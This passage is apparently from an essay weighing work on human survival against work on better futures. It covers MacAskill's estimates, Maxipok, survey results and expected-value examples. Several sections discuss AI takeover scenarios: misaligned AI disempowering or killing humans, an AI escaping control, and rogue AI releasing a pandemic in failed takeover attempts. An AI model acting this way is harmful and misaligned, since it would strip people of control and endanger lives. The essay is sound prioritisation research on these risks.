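The bleak AI takeover described earlier is worth 1.1 on a scale of 100, which is above MacAskill's near-zero cut-off of 0.1. It would therefore count as survival, and preventing it would count as work on flourishing. MacAskill admits that this can be unintuitive, but dividing futures by whether humans control them seemed no better to him, because that boundary is blurry too.

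A future full of astronomical suffering also counts as survival, since its value is far from zero. The model assumes that F is positive. If F were negative, raising S would do harm. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left negative futures out of their essays to keep the argument focused, and that such futures are worth attention.

The cut-off can also change which problem looks bigger, and by how much. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a future worth nothing, a 40% chance of one worth 1% of the best future and a 40% chance of one worth 19%. With MacAskill's cut-off, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the ratios are 8 and 36. If the cut-off is 5 points instead, futures worth 1% also count as catastrophes, so S falls to 40% and F rises to 19%. The ratios drop to about 2 and 3, even though the possible futures and their probabilities are the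 same.

### Can anyone improve the future in time?

MacAskill thinks that if the case for work on flourishing fails, it will probably be because the problem is too hard to make progress on. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, and a single company can fund alignment research. But legal rights for AI systems or rules for dividing up space would need governments to agree, and some people would resist them out of self-interest.

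MacAskill replies that work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, before researchers clarified the problem and founded organisations to address it. People can also start with small versions of later problems. For example, rules about who owns an asteroid's minerals could set a precedent for who owns other star systems.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge of hopelessness, but it doesn't address timing. A field that takes ten years to mature is of little use if superintelligence arrives in two. MacAskill concedes that the neglected kinds of flourishing work look better if AGI is at least three years away. Anyone who shares Christiano's fear of losing control in the very near term has a good reason to work on survival first.

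MacAskill roughly guesses that flourishing is a problem about 100 times larger than survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. If the differences in neglectedness and difficulty cancel out, as he suggests, work on flourishing should be about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. Yet *Introducing Better Futures* concludes only that it is "in the same ballpark of priority", which is easier to believe than the 100-fold estimate.

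Preventing extinction also has broader support. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that this makes extinction easier to work on but leaves the other problem more neglected. MacAskill agreed and thought neglect mattered more. He expects people to spend far more on survival once the danger is obvious, because most of them badly want to avoid dying soon. He thinks hardly anyone cares how people will use distant galaxies. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is less confident that fear will lead to action, since people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing.

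There may be a good reason for the lack of support. Tyler John, another participant in the debate, offered the "cynical and oversimplified" view that attempts to steer the long-term future are power grabs by people with particular values. MacAskill shares some of this worry about utopian projects. He wants to aim for *viatopia*, his term for a society with very little existential risk that keeps many futures open and makes major decisions after careful reflection. People who disagree about the ideal society could support this goal, though they would still have to agree on which options to keep open.

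Improvements also have to last. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, but Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. This disagreement probably matters more than the exact value of F, because a better institution that disappears after 200 years contributes almost nothing to a future lasting millions of years.

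### How much of the dispute is about words?

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe already covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential. If an AI-enabled dictatorship would permanently destroy 95% of the future's value, a follower of Maxipok should want to prevent it, because that would reduce existential risk. The same is true of unjust laws for digital minds, if they would permanently ruin most of the future. One critic suggested that most lock-ins that would keep humanity from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value. If so, Maxipok and the flourishing view would usually recommend the same work.

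MacAskill's estimates increase the overlap further, because they imply that even an average surviving future could count as a "drastic" loss. Raising F could then count as reducing existential risk, even though MacAskill presents the two as alternatives.

Nobody would call a 5% loss drastic, or a law that moves 2% of space to people with better values, so the dispute over the world government example and this law is not about words. MacAskill and Assadi want people to consider every *grand challenge*, which they define as an event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This threshold includes many changes that Maxipok leaves out. Whether such changes deserve much effort depends on whether anyone can predict that they will do good, which is much harder for a 0.1% improvement than for preventing a nuclear war.

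### What each definition favours

Tremlett's debate was about whether it was better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive, with "we" defined as all intelligent life originating on Earth. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century, because the AI systems would survive almost any disaster they caused. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% unless the world enforces a ban on superintelligence. Much of the gap comes from whether AI counts as part of "us". Colbourn expects AI to wipe out all other life, and thinks the AI itself would probably not count as life or matter morally.

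Moorhouse inferred that most work on existential risk does not really aim to prevent extinction. A participant in the related *Discussion thread* similarly classed nearly all work on AI risk as improving futures in which "we" survive, counting "we" as surviving even if every human dies.

The table shows how well common kinds of work serve four different aims.

| Work | Prevent human extinction | Prevent the end of all intelligent life from Earth | Prevent existential catastrophe | Raise the future's expected value |
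|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Well, if a takeover would probably kill everyone | Hardly, if AI counts as intelligent life | Well | Well |
| Limits on concentrated power | Hardly | Hardly | Well, if the regime would be permanent and bad enough | Well, even if the lasting loss would be small |
| Biosecurity | Well | Well, unless another species would later build a civilisation | Well, with the same exception | Well, with the same exception |
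| Slower AI development | Well, if the time makes AI safer | Hardly, if AI counts as intelligent life | Well, if the time makes AI safer | Well, if it also leads to wiser decisions |
| AI welfare | Hardly | Hardly | Well, only if mistreatment could ruin most of the future | Well |

Alignment research is valuable under most of these aims, but the aim affects what researchers should study. Someone who only wants to prevent a takeover needs an AI that stays under control. MacAskill also wants people to work out which values AI systems should have, so that even a system that escaped control and disempowered humanity might produce a good future, although this would not help the people it killed.

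The case for biosecurity depends partly on whether another species would evolve to replace humans. Mogensen is less hopeful about this than MacAskill, because he doubts that a culture that builds up technology over generations would evolve again. He therefore thinks an engineered pandemic may be the main way intelligent life from Earth could end.

Slower AI development gives researchers more time to make AI safe and societies more time to think before they make permanent decisions. It looks worse on person-affecting views, since people alive today may die before they benefit from AI. The case for work on AI welfare depends least on extinction and most on which beings count morally. This work may be urgent for someone who thinks digital minds will make up most of the future population, but it does almost nothing for someone whose only goal is human survival.

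### Priorities when nobody has to die

In the February 2026 survey of leaders working on existential risk, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more or much more effort into *AI-enabled human takeover*, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average answer was +0.78. Work on better futures averaged +0.51, and work on misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. That negative average came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, since those who expected it earlier leaned towards more work on misalignment.

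These answers are about where the next dollar or recruit should go, so they don't show that respondents thought misaligned AI was less dangerous. They may have thought it already had more of the field's attention. One critic noted that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, while others may have wanted more resources for every problem. The organisers had also recommended essays arguing for more work on human takeover, though they doubted that this influenced the answers much.

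A regime of this kind could be permanent without killing many people, so a definition of catastrophe that counts only deaths would miss the danger that most respondents wanted the field to work on more. Greenblatt takes a similar view of misaligned AI in his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks people should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%, and whether they put the chance that it causes extinction at 10% or 90%. Either way, humans lose power and the future is probably much worse.

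The earlier example supports him. It assigned a value of 100 to a good future, 20 to comfortable life under a misaligned AI and 0 to extinction. If a takeover has a 10% chance of causing extinction, its expected value is 18 and the loss is 82. If the chance is 90%, the loss is 98. The second loss is about a fifth larger, a difference that will rarely change anyone's priorities.

The death toll of an AI takeover matters more to someone who cares only about saving people alive today. Lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point saves about 21 million expected lives if takeovers kill a quarter of humanity on average, and about 75 million if they kill 90%. A pandemic project that saved 40 million expected lives for the same money would be a better choice than reducing takeover risk in the first case, but a worse one in the second.

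Some measures could also save lives without preventing a takeover. Greenblatt notes that rogue AI systems might kill many people in failed takeover attempts, for instance by releasing a pandemic. Better defences against disease could prevent many of those deaths even if another AI system later succeeded. Someone who thinks the loss depends almost entirely on who controls the future would see little value in these defences beyond the chance of delaying a takeover, but they could be the most valuable work for people who might catch the disease.
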